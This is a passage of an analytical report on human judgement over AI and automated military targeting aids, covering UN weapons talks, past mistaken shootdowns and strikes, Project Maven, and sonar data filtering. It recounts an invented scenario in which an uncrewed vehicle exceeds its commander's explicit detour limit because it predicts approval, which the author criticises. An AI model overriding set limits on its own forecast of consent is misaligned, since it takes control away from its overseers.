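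The main US policy on autonomous weapons, Directive 3000.09, which the Pentagon updated in 2023, requires designs that allow "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force". It does not specify what level is appropriate, and it governs weapon systems, so it does not settle what an analyst with a map of labelled vehicles should be able to see. Britain's 2022 policy similarly calls for "context-appropriate human involvement" in weapons that identify, select and attack targets.

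States also discuss human judgement in UN talks under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, a 1980 treaty that restricts weapons such as mines and blinding lasers. The talks concern autonomous weapons, so any resulting treaty might not affect decision aids. But the talks show that states are far from agreeing on what human control means.

*CCW GGE LAWS Rolling Text status 18 December 2025* (CCW GGE on LAWS, 2025), the draft from the talks on lethal autonomous weapons, called for "context-appropriate human judgement and control" throughout a weapon's life. It also called for realistic testing, and for training so that commanders and operators would understand what the weapon could and could not do. In January 2026, the chair moved the phrase on judgement and control from the part on existing humanitarian law to the part on duties specific to autonomous weapons, according to Reaching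 Critical Will's *CCW Report, Vol. 14, No. 1*. Human Rights Watch's *Statement to CCW GGE Consultation on Lethal Autonomous Weapons Systems* (2026) argued that the substance of control mattered more than the name, and that the text should ban systems without such control.

In March, the US delegation refused to accept the term "human control" and proposed "good faith human judgement and care", the peace organisation WILPF reported. Many other delegations found this too weak. The difference matters for a label-only display because an operator who approves the lorry full of families may be acting in good faith and taking great care. Good faith and care describe the operator's attitude and don't require the operator to have the facts.

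Campaigners wanted the text to say more about responsibility and bias. Stop Killer Robots' *Statement on Box V* (2026) welcomed the draft's line that responsibility and accountability cannot be transferred to machines, but added that both mean little without meaningful human control. The group also described automation bias as a threat to that control.

The experts adopted their final report, which used the wording "control and human judgment", by consensus on 4 September 2026. Their chair presented it the following week at a preparatory meeting. The United Nations' *Seventh Review Conference of the High Contracting Parties* provides an automatic transcript of that meeting, at which Austria complained that a few delegations had made fundamental changes at the last minute and that important paragraphs were missing. Russia accepted that human control was important but wanted each state to choose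 its own forms of control.

Other states had already recorded different readings of the new phrase. According to a United Nations transcript, Greece preferred the earlier wording but accepted the change because the text made clear that humans exercise the control. In another transcript, Türkiye said that the phrase created no new legal standard and did not require constant direct control. Engineers can therefore infer almost nothing from the consensus on this phrase about what an operator must be able to see.

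The convention's review conference in Geneva in November 2026 gave the experts two more years to develop an instrument and recommend whether it should be binding, as Anews reported in *UN sees progress on autonomous weapons regulation despite lack of binding treaty* (2026). The ICRC called this a missed opportunity and pointed out that 163 states had backed a call for negotiations in a UN General Assembly committee the month before. In *Global Treaty Needed to Combat Autonomous Weapons Threat* (2026), Human Rights Watch had asked for a one-year mandate to negotiate a binding protocol.

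Agreements in the UN talks on limiting autonomous weapons require consensus, so a few states can block them. LB.ua's *Росія заблокувала домовленість про обмеження автономної зброї під час переговорів в ООН* (2026), citing the Guardian, reported that Russia had drawn out the talks to resist stronger limits and that the United States had not supported binding rules. Anews' *Why is the world struggling to regulate ‘killer robots’?* (2026) explains that existing humanitarian law still applies to autonomous weapons. That law also applies to people who attack on a decision aid's advice.

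### Meaningful human control and meaningful human command

Meaningful human control has no agreed definition, but the usual definitions share several elements. Schwarz lists a predictable and well-tested system, trained operators, time to intervene, and adequate information about the target, the system and the context. A display that shows only a label is most likely to fall short on information about the target. Buying a more reliable classifier or retraining the operators would not fill that gap.

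Hepworth and colleagues think that control is the wrong aim for highly autonomous military machines. An enemy can jam a supervisor's radio link, and waiting for a person loses the speed the military wanted from the machine. They propose "meaningful human command" instead. It follows mission command, a doctrine in which a commander sets the purpose, limits and acceptable risk, and subordinates decide how to carry out the task.

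Devitt, who introduced the phrase in 2023, used it more narrowly to mean that a person would approve in advance what a machine may do in various situations, much as patients write directives about their future medical care. Hepworth and colleagues give the machine wider discretion within the commander's intent.

They illustrate the idea with an invented story in which an uncrewed vehicle carries a wounded soldier to hospital. The commander chooses a partly covered route from the three the vehicle offers, and asks to be told of any detour that adds more than 5% to the journey. A fallen tree then forces a 7% detour. The vehicle sends a request for guidance, but the message does not get through, so it takes the detour anyway. The commander approves the detour on learning of it, and the soldier reaches surgery.

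Hepworth and colleagues present the detour as mission command working well. But the machine also exceeded an explicit limit because it predicted that its commander would agree. That seems sensible when the only consequence is a slightly longer drive. If the limit had concerned whom to attack, the commander's later approval would be worth much less.

The proposal also has trouble with unanticipated facts, because an order to a machine, like a label from one, can cover only what somebody thought of beforehand. A human subordinate who sees families in the lorry can stop, even if nobody mentioned families, because they understand what the commander would want. Hepworth and colleagues accept that mutual trust between commander and subordinate doesn't carry over to machines and that shared understanding carries over only partly. They rely on training, testing and limits on the machine's decisions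 to compensate, but their story is fictional and they report no trial of the approach.

Their treatment of accountability is also difficult to apply to a particular death. Meaningful human control depends on whether an individual could understand the system and override it. Meaningful human command relies on the whole team's rules and norms and places accountability with the military unit. The unit-level approach usefully includes people other than the operator, such as those who set the time limit or chose the display. But if a unit killed the families in the lorry, investigators would still have to establish which members knew, or could have found out, that the families were there.

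## What operators saw in real shootdowns and strikes

Military systems often record their own data, so investigators can sometimes work out what the people involved in a mistaken attack could have known. Official inquiries have examined a US cruiser's shooting down of an Iranian airliner in 1988, two Patriot missile shootdowns in 2003 and a drone strike in Kabul in 2021. Their findings make it possible to compare what the sensors recorded, what the screens displayed, what people believed and whether more data would plausibly have changed the outcome. These incidents predate today's AI decision aids or, as far as the public findings show, did not depend on them, but each began with an identification that somebody could have questioned.

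### USS Vincennes, 1988

On 3 July 1988, the US cruiser Vincennes shot down Iran Air Flight 655 over the Persian Gulf, killing all 290 people on board. The Airbus had left Bandar Abbas, an airport that Iran's air force also used, on a scheduled flight to Dubai. The crew of the Vincennes believed the airliner was an Iranian F-14 fighter diving towards them.

The U.S. Department of Defense's *Formal Investigation into the Circumstances Surrounding the Downing of Iran Air Flight* (1988) compares the crew's testimony with the ship's data tapes. The US military was investigating itself, which is a reason to be cautious about its verdict that nobody was culpable. The tapes are much better evidence because they recorded the aircraft's movements second by second and every button the main operators pressed.

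The ship's Aegis combat system, which tracks aircraft by radar and controls the missiles, detected the airliner 47 nautical miles away. It recorded the airliner climbing steadily to 13,500 feet inside a civil air corridor, flying at about 380 knots by the end. The airliner's transponder, a radio that answers identification signals, sent only a Mode III code, which civil and military aircraft both use.

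The operators couldn't judge a contact's size from the radar picture, so nobody could have recognised an airliner from it. The most useful evidence was the aircraft's altitude and whether it was rising or falling. Each operator's console listed the altitude on a small character readout, but Captain Will Rogers and his senior officers relied mainly on four large screens. These showed each aircraft as a symbol and could give its course and speed, but not its live altitude. To check for a dive, an officer had to look down at a console, select the aircraft and compare successive altitude readings.

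The F-14 identification came from a separate device that displayed transponder replies. When the identification operator selected the airliner over Bandar Abbas, the device was set to receive replies from that location, but it did not follow the aircraft automatically. He left it set to that location for almost 90 seconds, and it probably picked up a military Mode II code from an aircraft on the ground. Intelligence reports had linked that code to Iranian F-14s, so he announced an F-14, and another operator added "F-14" to the airliner's symbol on the large screen. The main system never attached the Mode II code to the airliner.

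The aircraft had a hostile label before this happened. Standing orders required ships to mark every track from Iran "unknown, assumed enemy", although more than 1,000 commercial flights a week used the Gulf region. The large screen also showed the 20-mile-wide air corridor as a single line. Rogers found the aircraft's position suspicious because it was three or four miles off the centre, but it was well inside the corridor.

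After the shootdown, crew members recalled altitudes that together described a dive. The first and last rows below come from the same man.

| Distance from the ship | Altitude recalled | Altitude recorded |
|---|---|---|
| 25 nautical miles | 12,000 feet | 8,400 feet |
| 22 nautical miles | 10,300 feet | 9,200 feet |
| 15 nautical miles | 7,700 feet | 11,000 feet |
| 10 nautical miles | 7,800 feet | 12,950 feet |

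These accounts are from memory and may not match what the men saw at the time. One man remembered an altitude of 7,800 feet at about the moment of impact, but the aircraft was at that altitude 33 seconds later, as it fell. However, at least one petty officer was reporting a descent over the internal radio before the ship fired its missiles. Navy medical experts suggested that stress had led the petty officer to fit the data to an attack he already expected, which they called "scenario fulfillment". The U.S. Department of Defense also considered a simpler explanation, that he or his listeners had confused distance with altitude. As the airliner approached, its distance fell through 11, 10 and 9 miles, which would sound like a dive to anyone who took the numbers for thousands of feet.

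Track numbers may also have confused the crew. The airliner began as track 4474 but became 4131 when the Vincennes adopted a number from another ship. A British warship then reported a friendly strike aircraft more than 100 miles away as 4474. About two minutes before the firing, an operator on the Vincennes called up that track for five seconds, when the strike aircraft was flying at 448 knots. Crew members later recalled the airliner flying at about 445 knots, though the similarity may be a coincidence. The inquiry found that no other aircraft had used the number 4131, but someone who asked about 4474 could still have received the strike aircraft's data.

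Rogers's main air-defence adviser had the correct altitude on his console but didn't check it before passing on the report of a dive. He later testified that "data to me doesn't mean anything, because I reacted to people". He knew the people making the reports and considered them reliable. Another officer had stood up and called out that the aircraft might be commercial, and Rogers raised a hand to acknowledge him.

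Rogers was directing a gunfight with Iranian boats and had only 3 minutes and 40 seconds between learning of the aircraft and deciding to fire. The ship was turning so sharply that equipment fell over. One operator pressed a button more than 20 times to request a radar to guide the missiles, while the officer who had to authorise it kept pressing the wrong buttons. People struggling with familiar controls were unlikely to work out a trend from a column of numbers.

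The frigate USS Sides, about 18 miles away, was tracking the same aircraft. Its captain heard the report of an F-14 but judged the aircraft no threat, partly because it would not pass close to his ship and F-14s had little ability to attack ships. He noted an altitude of 11,000 feet and turned his attention elsewhere. Two of his crew said they had identified a civilian pilgrim flight and told an officer, but the officer did not remember this. The captain's decision shows that people could judge this aircraft better without a more advanced radar. It is not evidence that the Sides crew were more competent, because their ship was not in a gunfight and the aircraft was not flying at it.

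The senior officers who reviewed the inquiry disagreed about whether correct altitude reports would have saved the airliner. Admiral William Crowe, chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, thought it unlikely, because an aircraft at 13,000 feet could still have attacked and the ship would still have regarded it as possibly hostile. General George Crist, the regional commander, thought the false report of a dive may have been pivotal. The lead investigator concluded that Rogers might not have fired if he had relied only on the Aegis data.

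Crist's view seems more plausible. When the aircraft came within 20 miles, Rogers had already held his fire against his adviser's recommendation, because his sensors had detected no signals from a fighter's radar. He was evidently still willing to act on evidence against an attack. A large "climbing" beside the symbol would have contradicted the adviser without anyone having to look down.

Crowe recommended that the Navy consider showing "ascending" or "descending" on the large screens. The Los Angeles Times' *Iran Airbus Crash Tied to U.S. Errors* reported that Defense Secretary Frank Carlucci promised changes to the displays. Crowe also said Aegis had "performed as designed", which is probably true, but the design left altitude off the screens the captain was using.

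### The Patriot shootdowns, 2003

During the 2003 invasion of Iraq, US Patriot air-defence batteries shot down two friendly aircraft, killing all three people aboard. The Patriot's software classifies objects partly by how they move, and the crew see the result as a symbol on a screen.

On 23 March, a British Tornado was returning to its base in Kuwait. The radar tracked the aircraft, but the software displayed it as an anti-radiation missile (a weapon that homes in on radar transmitters) flying straight at the battery. The crew sent an identification signal and got no reply, probably because the Tornado's transponder had failed. They had about a minute to decide, and they fired in self-defence. Unlike the crew of the Vincennes, who had misread correct data, this crew correctly read a display that was wrong.

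In findings published in 2004, a British board of inquiry blamed several things besides the transponder. The criteria for recognising an anti-radiation missile covered weapons from all over the world, not just those Iraq might use, and were broad enough to include a landing Tornado. The Army had trained the crew to react quickly and trust the system, but had not focused on spotting false alarms. The battery's own communications equipment was still on its way from the United States, so the battery relied on a radio relay through a nearby unit and lacked the wider picture of aircraft in the area.

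The board thought the system would probably have reclassified the Tornado if the crew had waited, because the aircraft's flight path was about to change. That was reasonable in hindsight, but a crew who waited for a real missile to change course might have died. Seeing the radar return without its symbol would not have helped the crew much. They needed to know why the software had classified the track as a missile and whether a friendly aircraft was due on that route. A link to the regional air picture might have answered the second question within the minute they had.

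On 2 April, a Patriot battery shot down a US Navy F/A-18 over Iraq and killed its pilot. This time, the system had mistaken the aircraft for a ballistic missile. Ballistic missiles arrive so fast that a crew has even less time to question the system's classification, especially if the software is set to fire automatically unless somebody stops it.

In 2005, the Defense Science Board, which advises the Pentagon, reviewed Patriot's performance. It counted about 41,000 flights by coalition aircraft and nine engagements of Iraqi ballistic missiles. If the software misclassified only one flight in 10,000 as a ballistic missile, it would produce about four false alarms. Even if it also detected all nine real missiles, only about 69% of its alarms would be correct, a share called the positive predictive value (PPV). For a type of missile that the enemy never fires, every alarm is false, so the PPV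 is zero. Some 60 batteries were deployed and several could track the same aircraft, so there were far more than 41,000 opportunities for error.

The Defense Science Board recommended giving operators more control over the system, along with better identification and communications. The crew who shot down the Tornado believed that a missile was about to hit them, so more control, such as a button to stop their own missile, would have been of little use unless they also received evidence that the symbol might be wrong.

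### The Kabul drone strike, 2021

The people who ordered the US drone strike in Kabul on 29 August 2021 had plenty of video. The drone fired a missile at a white Toyota Corolla in a courtyard and killed ten civilians, seven of them children. The driver, Zemari Ahmadi, worked for an American aid organisation. Three days earlier, a suicide bomber had killed 13 US service members and many Afghans at the city's airport, and US forces expected another attack.

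Intelligence reports had warned that the attackers would use a white Corolla, a very common car in Kabul. Drones followed Ahmadi's Corolla for about eight hours and recorded a man driving around the city, stopping at buildings and working with other people to load containers into the car. The analysts thought this looked like preparation for a bombing. Ahmadi's colleagues later explained that he had been doing his normal work and taking containers of water home.

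People interpreted the video to fit a description from an intelligence report, and each ordinary stop then seemed to confirm that they had found the right car. This error did not require a classifier to misidentify the car. After the missile hit, officials also took a second burst of fire as evidence of explosives on board, but military reviewers later thought a gas tank was a more likely cause.

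Lieutenant General Sami Said, the US Air Force's inspector general, presented his review of the strike in November 2021. He found no violation of the law and attributed the strike to mistakes in carrying out the operation, combined with confirmation bias (favouring evidence that supports what one already believes) and breakdowns in communication. When reviewers went back over the video, they found a child visible about two minutes before the launch, but Said considered the child easy to miss.

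The analysts would have needed an informant, a phone call or a map of aid organisations to learn who Ahmadi was and why he had stopped at those buildings, one of which was his employer's office. No drone camera could have shown them that. But evidence of the child was already on the screen. If one person had been assigned only to search the courtyard for civilians, and had a direct way to stop the strike, two minutes might have been enough time to stop it.

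Said recommended similar measures, including steps to counter confirmation bias and improve the check for civilians before a strike. The advice makes sense, but nobody can test whether it would have changed the outcome of that strike. A second person who had heard all day about a bomber in a white Corolla might also have missed the child.

Video was still useful in the Kabul strike. It gave the strike team a chance to see the child, which a map with only the label "suspected car bomb" would not have done, and it gave the later review much more to examine.

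### Project Maven in Somalia

Investigators of the first three incidents could examine the information people had in front of them. Almost nothing comparable is public about early strikes that used Project Maven, the forerunner of the Maven Smart System.

*Maven's dawn* (Shabibi, 2026) is an investigation of Maven's use, written for the civilian-harm monitor Airwars. It was published jointly with The Intercept, where it appeared on 18 November as *When the U.S. Military Implemented AI, Civilian Deaths Rose* (2026). It draws on a book by the journalist Katrina Manson, who reports that Maven arrived at a base for US special forces in Somalia in December 2017. Because the number of strikes that used Maven there remains classified, Airwars compared all alleged US strikes in Somalia in the two years before that month with those in the two years after. Bot Mutiny's *Project Maven Somalia Civilian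 Deaths Rose, Airwars Data* (2026), a summary of the Intercept article, gives the following counts. The last row is calculated from them.

| | Two years before | Two years after |
|---|---|---|
| Alleged US strikes | 64 | 153 |
| Minimum civilian deaths | 25 | 79 |
| Strikes with reports of civilian casualties | About 1 in 7 | More than 1 in 5 |
| Minimum deaths per 100 strikes | 39 | 52 |

Minimum documented deaths more than tripled, but most of the increase went with the larger number of strikes. At the earlier rate, 153 strikes would have killed about 60 civilians, which accounts for about 35 of the 54 additional deaths. The other 19 go with a higher death toll per strike. The increase in the share of strikes that harmed civilians, from 1 in 7 to 1 in 5, is less certain. With these numbers of strikes, a difference that large would occur by chance about a quarter of the time even if the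 underlying risk had not changed.

US policy changed shortly before Maven arrived. The Intercept (2020) reported that President Trump designated parts of Somalia "areas of active hostilities" in March 2017. This removed Obama-era rules that required near certainty before a strike. The administration also let officers lower in the chain of command approve strikes, and the military used more private contractors, according to Bot Mutiny. Any of these changes could have led to more strikes and civilian deaths even without AI.

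The military's own figures suggest that strikes had increased before Maven could have had much effect. *AFRICOM Pushes Back Against Claims of Civilian Casualties* (Air & Space Forces Magazine, 2019) reports that US Africa Command counted 35 strikes in 2017, 47 in 2018 and 28 in the first part of 2019, a total of 110. PRI (2019) reported that the command had also counted 110 since June 2017, so nearly all the 2017 strikes must have come in June or later. That is about five a month, compared with about four a month in 2018, Maven's first full year in Somalia. The pace rose again in 2019. Airwars's monthly figures may look different because it also counts alleged strikes that the military has not acknowledged, but its two-year totals combine periods with very different rules.

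Maven may still have contributed to the harm, because one of its purposes was to find more targets faster and some of the additional strikes may have resulted from it. In that case, an analysis of deaths per strike alone would miss most of the harm. A system could identify targets more accurately than people and still increase the number of civilians killed if it led to many more attacks.

To tell these possibilities apart, researchers would need a list of strikes showing which ones used a Maven detection, what rules applied and how the analyst checked the label. They could then compare strikes with and without Maven in the same months and areas. Even then, strikes that used Maven might have harmed more civilians because commanders used it for the hardest cases. Bot Mutiny quotes the investigation's warning that drawing significant conclusions about AI's role is "nigh impossible" without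 more disclosure.

The investigation concluded more firmly that there is no evidence that Maven reduced harm or made targeting more accurate. Palantir, when asked about the findings, said its technology was critical to protecting civilians in war. The Intercept article contains no reply from the Pentagon. US Africa Command's earlier record gives little reassurance. PRI reported that the command denied killing any civilians in Somalia until April 2019, when it acknowledged at least two civilian casualties from a strike a year earlier. According to Air & Space Forces Magazine, the command argued that al-Shabaab, the armed group it was fighting, had used old or doctored footage and coerced people into making false claims. That may be true of some allegations, but it does not show that the others were false.

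According to Bot Mutiny, Manson's book also reports that Maven's first models had a detection accuracy below 30%, and sometimes below 10%, in unfamiliar terrain and uncertain conditions. These figures may not apply to Somalia, since the developers trained the first models on thousands of hours of drone video from that country. It is also unclear whether "accuracy" means the PPV or the hit rate. Analysts would have had good reason to check every box if the PPV was that low, and reason to keep searching outside the boxes if the hit rate was that low.

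Shabibi describes only one strike in detail. In October 2019, US special forces were raiding the compound of the Islamic State leader Abu Bakr al-Baghdadi near the village of Barisha, Syria, when Maven detected a vehicle that human observers had missed. The ground commander called in an attack, which killed two men and blew off the right arm of a third, Barakat, who said they were farm labourers driving home from an olive press.

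If Barakat's account is right, the software had correctly detected a vehicle, and the mistake was treating its occupants as a threat. The US military rejected his claim and never released the results of a second review. We therefore cannot say whether the commander saw video of the vehicle, how long anyone watched it or whether anything on the screen suggested that the men were civilians.

### Access to usable evidence

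The Aegis data on the Vincennes were correct, but the system did not identify types of aircraft, so it could not have told the crew that this one was an airliner. It could only show that the aircraft was climbing and had sent no military code. The crew's mistake is therefore a weak argument for leaving the decision to the machine. It is also a weak argument for showing officers less data. If the Navy had removed the altitude readouts as too complicated, the crew would have been left with the labels "F-14" and "assumed enemy", both of which were false.

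The cases also don't support giving people all the data. Rogers had several screens and dozens of voices competing for his attention, and the analysts in Kabul had hours of video. One piece of evidence that fitted an innocent explanation much better than a hostile one would probably have helped, if it had reached somebody who could still act on it. That evidence was the aircraft's climb in the Vincennes case and the child in Kabul. The Patriot crew needed to know that a friendly aircraft was due, and that information had to come from outside the battery.

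The Vincennes and Kabul cases show that seeing the data is not sufficient to prevent a wrong attack, and either case alone would be enough to show it. These cases are weaker evidence about how often access helps, because inquiries seldom follow attacks that did not happen. The day before the Vincennes fired, the crew of another US warship, the Halsey, warned away an Iranian F-14 that they considered potentially threatening, and nobody formally investigated what they had seen on their screens. To estimate how many wrong attacks better evidence would prevent, militaries would also have to record the occasions when somebody looked at the data and held fire.

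## When people cannot inspect all the sensor data

A crew on watch can't study sensor data second by second, as the inquiry into the Vincennes shootdown could with the ship's data tapes. Some sensors produce more data than a crew could look at even with nothing else to do. The case for removing people from the data is that if a person has to see or hear everything first, most of it will go unexamined, arrive too late or never leave the sensor.

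### Passive sonar and the volume of data

A passive sonar picks up the noise of ships and submarines without sending out any sound. After the First World War, operators listened through simple hydrophones (underwater microphones), and later turned an array of them to find the direction a sound came from. Digital computers changed this by processing sound from many directions at once, as Rogoyski and James explain in *Data Processing in Passive Sonar Systems*, a 1993 article on Royal Navy sonar.

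*Defense Applications of Acoustic Signal Processing* (Ferguson, 2019) describes beamforming, in which a computer combines the hydrophones' outputs so that sounds from a chosen direction reinforce one another and noise from other directions partly cancels out. Suppose two hydrophones are 1.5 metres apart, and sound travels through the water at 1,500 metres per second. The noise of a ship in line with them reaches the far hydrophone a thousandth of a second after the near one. If the computer delays the near hydrophone's signal by that amount and adds the two signals, the ship's noise lines up and gets stronger, while the noise of a ship off to the side doesn't line up and gains less.

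For a row of hydrophones d metres apart, and a ship at an angle θ from the row, the delay between neighbours is

delay = d × cos θ / c,

where c is the speed of sound. The computer repeats the sum with different delays for each direction, and each result is a beam. With 100 hydrophones and unrelated noise at each, the ratio of signal to noise can improve up to a hundredfold.

Longer arrays can detect quieter submarines, but their beams are narrower, so covering the same water takes more beams. A very long array can also estimate distance from the curve of the arriving sound wave, which divides each beam into several cells. South, Cronin and colleagues, in *Technologies for Sonar Processing* (1998), describe arrays of 50 to 1,000 hydrophones that produced up to 30 megabytes a second. Before 1985, their laboratory printed the processed recordings for analysis, using more than 100,000 sheets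 of paper for one missile submarine's mission.

If an array has 100 beams and an operator listens to each for ten seconds, a full round takes nearly 17 minutes. A brief clang has about one chance in 100 of coming from the beam in the operator's headphones. An employee of Mind Foundry, an AI company that sells a remedy, claims in Defence Online that operators often listen to only part of the space because there are too many beams. The arithmetic supports this claim. One common display plots the total sound energy from each direction over time, which can show operators where to listen, but they can learn little from it about whether the source is a trawler or a submarine.

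People also tire during long watches. *Methods for Mitigating the Vigilance Decrement in an Auditory Sonar Monitoring Task* (Arrabito, Abel and Lam, 2007) reports that researchers began studying this problem because wartime radar operators missed blips after only about 30 minutes on watch. Sonar watches on ships and submarines typically last 8 to 12 hours, and days or weeks can pass without a target. The review found no available data on sonar operators' real performance, so it is uncertain how badly this problem affects detection at sea.

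Rogoyski and James thought people were undoubtedly better than the software of 1993 at telling a vessel from noise, but concluded that software would outperform any operator given enough data. Suppose an operator recognises 90% of the vessels in the beams they examine, but has time to examine only 20 of 100 beams. If the vessels are spread evenly across the beams, the operator finds 18% of them. Software that examines every beam but recognises only 60% of the vessels finds more than three times as many.

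Now suppose the software's detections fall within 20 beams and the operator listens to those. If the operator recognises 90% of the vessels the software has found, together they confirm 54% of all vessels, and the operator can also reject many of the false alarms. The volume of data is a good reason to let software choose the beams, but not to withhold the sound of those beams from the operator.

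### Sensors with little bandwidth

Sometimes a sensor's sound or picture cannot reach a person. The National Research Council's *Distributed Remote Sensing for Naval Undersea Warfare* (2007) examined networks of sensors that would watch for submarines far from any ship. Such sensors can send messages about 35 miles through the water as sound, but only at a very low data rate, and an enemy may detect the transmission. A cable avoids both problems but has to be laid first.

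The table is based on an assumed link speed of 5,000 bits a second. The sizes are illustrative, except in the last row, which uses the peak rate from South and colleagues.

| What the sensor sends | Size in bits | Time to send |
|---|---|---|
| Label, position and time | 200 | 0.04 seconds |
| Grey image crop, 64 by 64 pixels | 33,000 | 7 seconds |
| Ten seconds of compressed sound from one beam | 80,000 | 16 seconds |
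| One minute of compressed video | 120 million | 6.7 hours |
| One second of data from a large sonar array | 240 million | 13 hours |

The video can't be sent, so the software has to select or interpret something before it transmits. The same is true of a drone when an enemy is jamming its radio link. The label is small enough to send, and so is a crop, a small piece cut from the image. A crop takes seven seconds to send and might show the tarpaulin on the farm lorry, but it would leave out the surroundings and wouldn't help with a vehicle that the detector missed.

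Sending only the label helps a hidden sensor avoid detection, because a longer message gives the enemy more time to find it. The sensor could send a cropped image or a sound clip only on request. If the messages travel as sound through water, the request and the reply would each take about 40 seconds to cover 35 miles, so the answer would take well over a minute to arrive.

Low bandwidth also takes classification away from the people who do it best. In 2007, the National Research Council wanted future sensors to detect and classify targets on their own, but it also reported that no algorithm could match the Navy's acoustic intelligence specialists, who trained for nearly ten years. Software could, however, take over more routine classifications. Software has improved greatly since then, but a navy would still need to test it against such specialists before relying on its labels.

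### A hundred seconds to respond

The anti-ship missile from the discussion of the law, detected at 30 kilometres and flying at 300 metres per second, arrives in 100 seconds. Suppose the crew want to hit it while it is still 10 kilometres away, using an interceptor that averages 900 metres per second. The missile reaches that point after 67 seconds and the interceptor takes 11 seconds to get there, so the crew must launch within about 56 seconds of detection. If establishing a radar track and preparing the launcher take 15 seconds, about 40 remain for identifying the missile and deciding. A crew that had to assess four such missiles in turn within that time would have about 10 seconds for each.

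Looking at the radar picture would seldom help a person identify an object, because an echo does not show wings or markings. The useful evidence is the object's speed, height and course, which software can measure and compare much faster than a person. A ship's last defence against a missile is a rapid-firing gun. If the gun opens fire when the missile is 2 kilometres away, the ship has less than seven seconds before impact, and navies accept fully automatic operation of such guns.

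Human judgement is still possible, but most of it has to come earlier. The commander can decide when to switch on the automatic mode, and engineers can test which objects meet its criteria. In 2003, a Patriot battery whose criteria were too broad shot down a British Tornado. The crew can also let the software release decoys and use their 40 seconds to decide whether to fire an interceptor. Releasing decoys because of a false alarm only wastes some decoys, but an interceptor could kill an aircrew.

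This argument applies only when an operator must decide before an incoming weapon arrives. An operator watching a parked lorry doesn't face that deadline, although the lorry may drive away while they check the video.

### The pace of US strikes on Iran

US forces struck more than 1,000 targets in the first 24 hours of their war on Iran, which began on 28 February 2026, according to military fact sheets and statements that Defense One (2026) compiled. That is one target every 86 seconds on average. The figure doesn't measure how long anyone had to check each target.

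Teams can review many targets in parallel, just as a factory can finish a car every minute even though each car takes a day to build. The number under review at any moment equals the number finished per day multiplied by the days each review takes. If each review took six hours, or a quarter of a day, finishing 1,000 targets a day would mean 250 reviews in progress. If 100 teams split those 1,000 targets and worked around the clock, each on one target at a time, they would have 2.4 hours per target.

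Much of the preparation also came before the war. CSIS's *Assessing the Air Campaign After Three Weeks* reports that the first day's strikes drew on a long-standing target list. The U.S. Army's *Hegseth says 'Epic Fury' goals in Iran are 'laser-focused'* quotes General Dan Caine, chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, as saying that planning against these targets took "months, and in some cases, years". The first day is therefore weak evidence that AI sped up the checking of targets. Georgia Tech's *US Military Leans Into AI for Attack on Iran* (2026) cites the Washington Post's claim that AI helped make the scale of the strikes possible. That may be right, since AI can help set priorities among targets already on a list. But Newsmax reports that the Pentagon and Palantir declined to comment on Maven's performance in the war, and its explainer assumes that Maven was central to the pace of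 the strikes.

Early preparation is also risky because a building's use can change. Newsmax, citing other media, says that the first day's targets included a school in a former military complex. Iran said the attack killed 168 children. These reports don't show whether AI helped select the building or what anyone reviewed before the strike. If they are right about its history, the label "military complex" was once correct, and even after years of planning, planners still needed to check who was using the building shortly before the strike.

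Coverage of the following weeks gave a lower figure of 300 to 500 targets a day. Newsmax and Army Recognition's *U.S. Sustains 500 Daily Air Strikes on Iran* (2026) both credit it to CSIS, but the Army Recognition headline gives only the upper end and refers to strikes instead of targets, although one target can take several strikes. The figure comes from a CSIS analysis by Mark Cancian and Chris Park, which Army Recognition dates to 25 March. They found that the pace settled at this level after the tenth day, and gave aircraft maintenance and crew rest as reasons. They also thought it likely that the original target list was running out, so that staff had to identify and validate new targets.

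CENTCOM's totals suggest that the range fits that period but not the whole war. *Operation Epic Fury Fact Sheet The First 13 Days* (2026) gives about 6,000 targets, and *Operation Epic Fury Fact Sheet The First 29 Days* (2026) gives more than 11,000, an average of about 310 a day over the next 16 days. *Operation Epic Fury Fact Sheet* (2026) puts the total at more than 13,000 by 6 April, which suggests about 220 a day since day 29. Because the totals are rounded, the last average could be anywhere from about 110 to 330.

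US forces struck 300 to 500 targets a day, or one every three to five minutes. Like the 86-second figure, this interval does not measure how long people spent reviewing each target. The risk of hurried review may even have been greater in the later weeks, despite the slower pace, because staff were then finding and checking new targets during the fighting. To tell whether review was hurried, one would need to know how long people spent on each target, what they looked at and how many proposed targets they rejected.

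### Filtering and interpretation

Software can reduce a person's work by filtering the data they examine or by examining the data for them. With filtering, the person still sees or hears the sensor rendering of the data the software selects. If the software examines the data for them, the person receives only an interpretation.

Rogoyski and James describe a sonar tracker that showed the operator both the original plot of frequency against time and an enhanced version. The operator made the initial detection, and the software then followed the sound so that the operator could search other beams. *From Signals to Evidence* (2026) describes a newer system that estimates whether a target is present, its bearing and the frequencies of its steady tones, and uses a language model to produce a structured report. An operator could use the report as a guide to listening if it came with the sound,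 but would otherwise have only a longer label.

Filtering is usually easier to defend, but it hides mistakes as well. Operators discover false alarms when they check them, but nobody checks the real targets that a filter rejects. A crew may therefore think highly of a filter that misses a third of all submarines, because they only know about the ones it found. If engineers retrain the software only on data that people reviewed, the training data will also leave out the missed submarines.

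Premus (2025) describes software that searches 32 sonar beams for whale calls in real time, with its threshold set to give one false alarm an hour, few enough for a person to listen to easily. But raising a threshold to reduce false alarms also makes the software miss more faint calls, and someone who hears only the alarms cannot tell how many it missed.

Some filters also discard the sounds that people are best at noticing. Software that looks for steady tones can miss a brief squeak or clang. Rogoyski and James say the original sound remained useful for such signals, and Arrabito and colleagues note that human hearing is excellent at picking them out of noise.

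### Sampling what the software rejected

Reviewing a random sample of the rejected data can reveal roughly how much a filter misses. If the software rejected R recordings, and people find m targets in a random sample of n of them, then

estimated missed targets = R × m / n.

Suppose the software rejects 100,000 ten-second sonar recordings, which would take 278 hours to hear. Reviewers listen to a random 2,000 in under six hours and find vessels in four, which suggests that about 200 of the rejected recordings contain vessels. If the software correctly flagged 800 others, its estimated miss rate is 200 out of 1,000, or 20%. This estimate is useful but imprecise because the sample contained only four misses, and the 95% confidence interval runs from about 6% to 39%.

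The reviewers make mistakes too. If they recognise only 80% of the vessels in the sample, the best estimate rises to 250 missed recordings and a miss rate of 24%. A supervisor can measure the reviewers' errors by adding recordings of known vessels to the sample, which may also keep them alert. Arrabito and colleagues cite an experiment in which people searching a sonar display found more targets, and found them faster, when researchers added artificial ones. Adding test signals before the filter would check the software as well, but only for the kinds of vessel that somebody thought to include.

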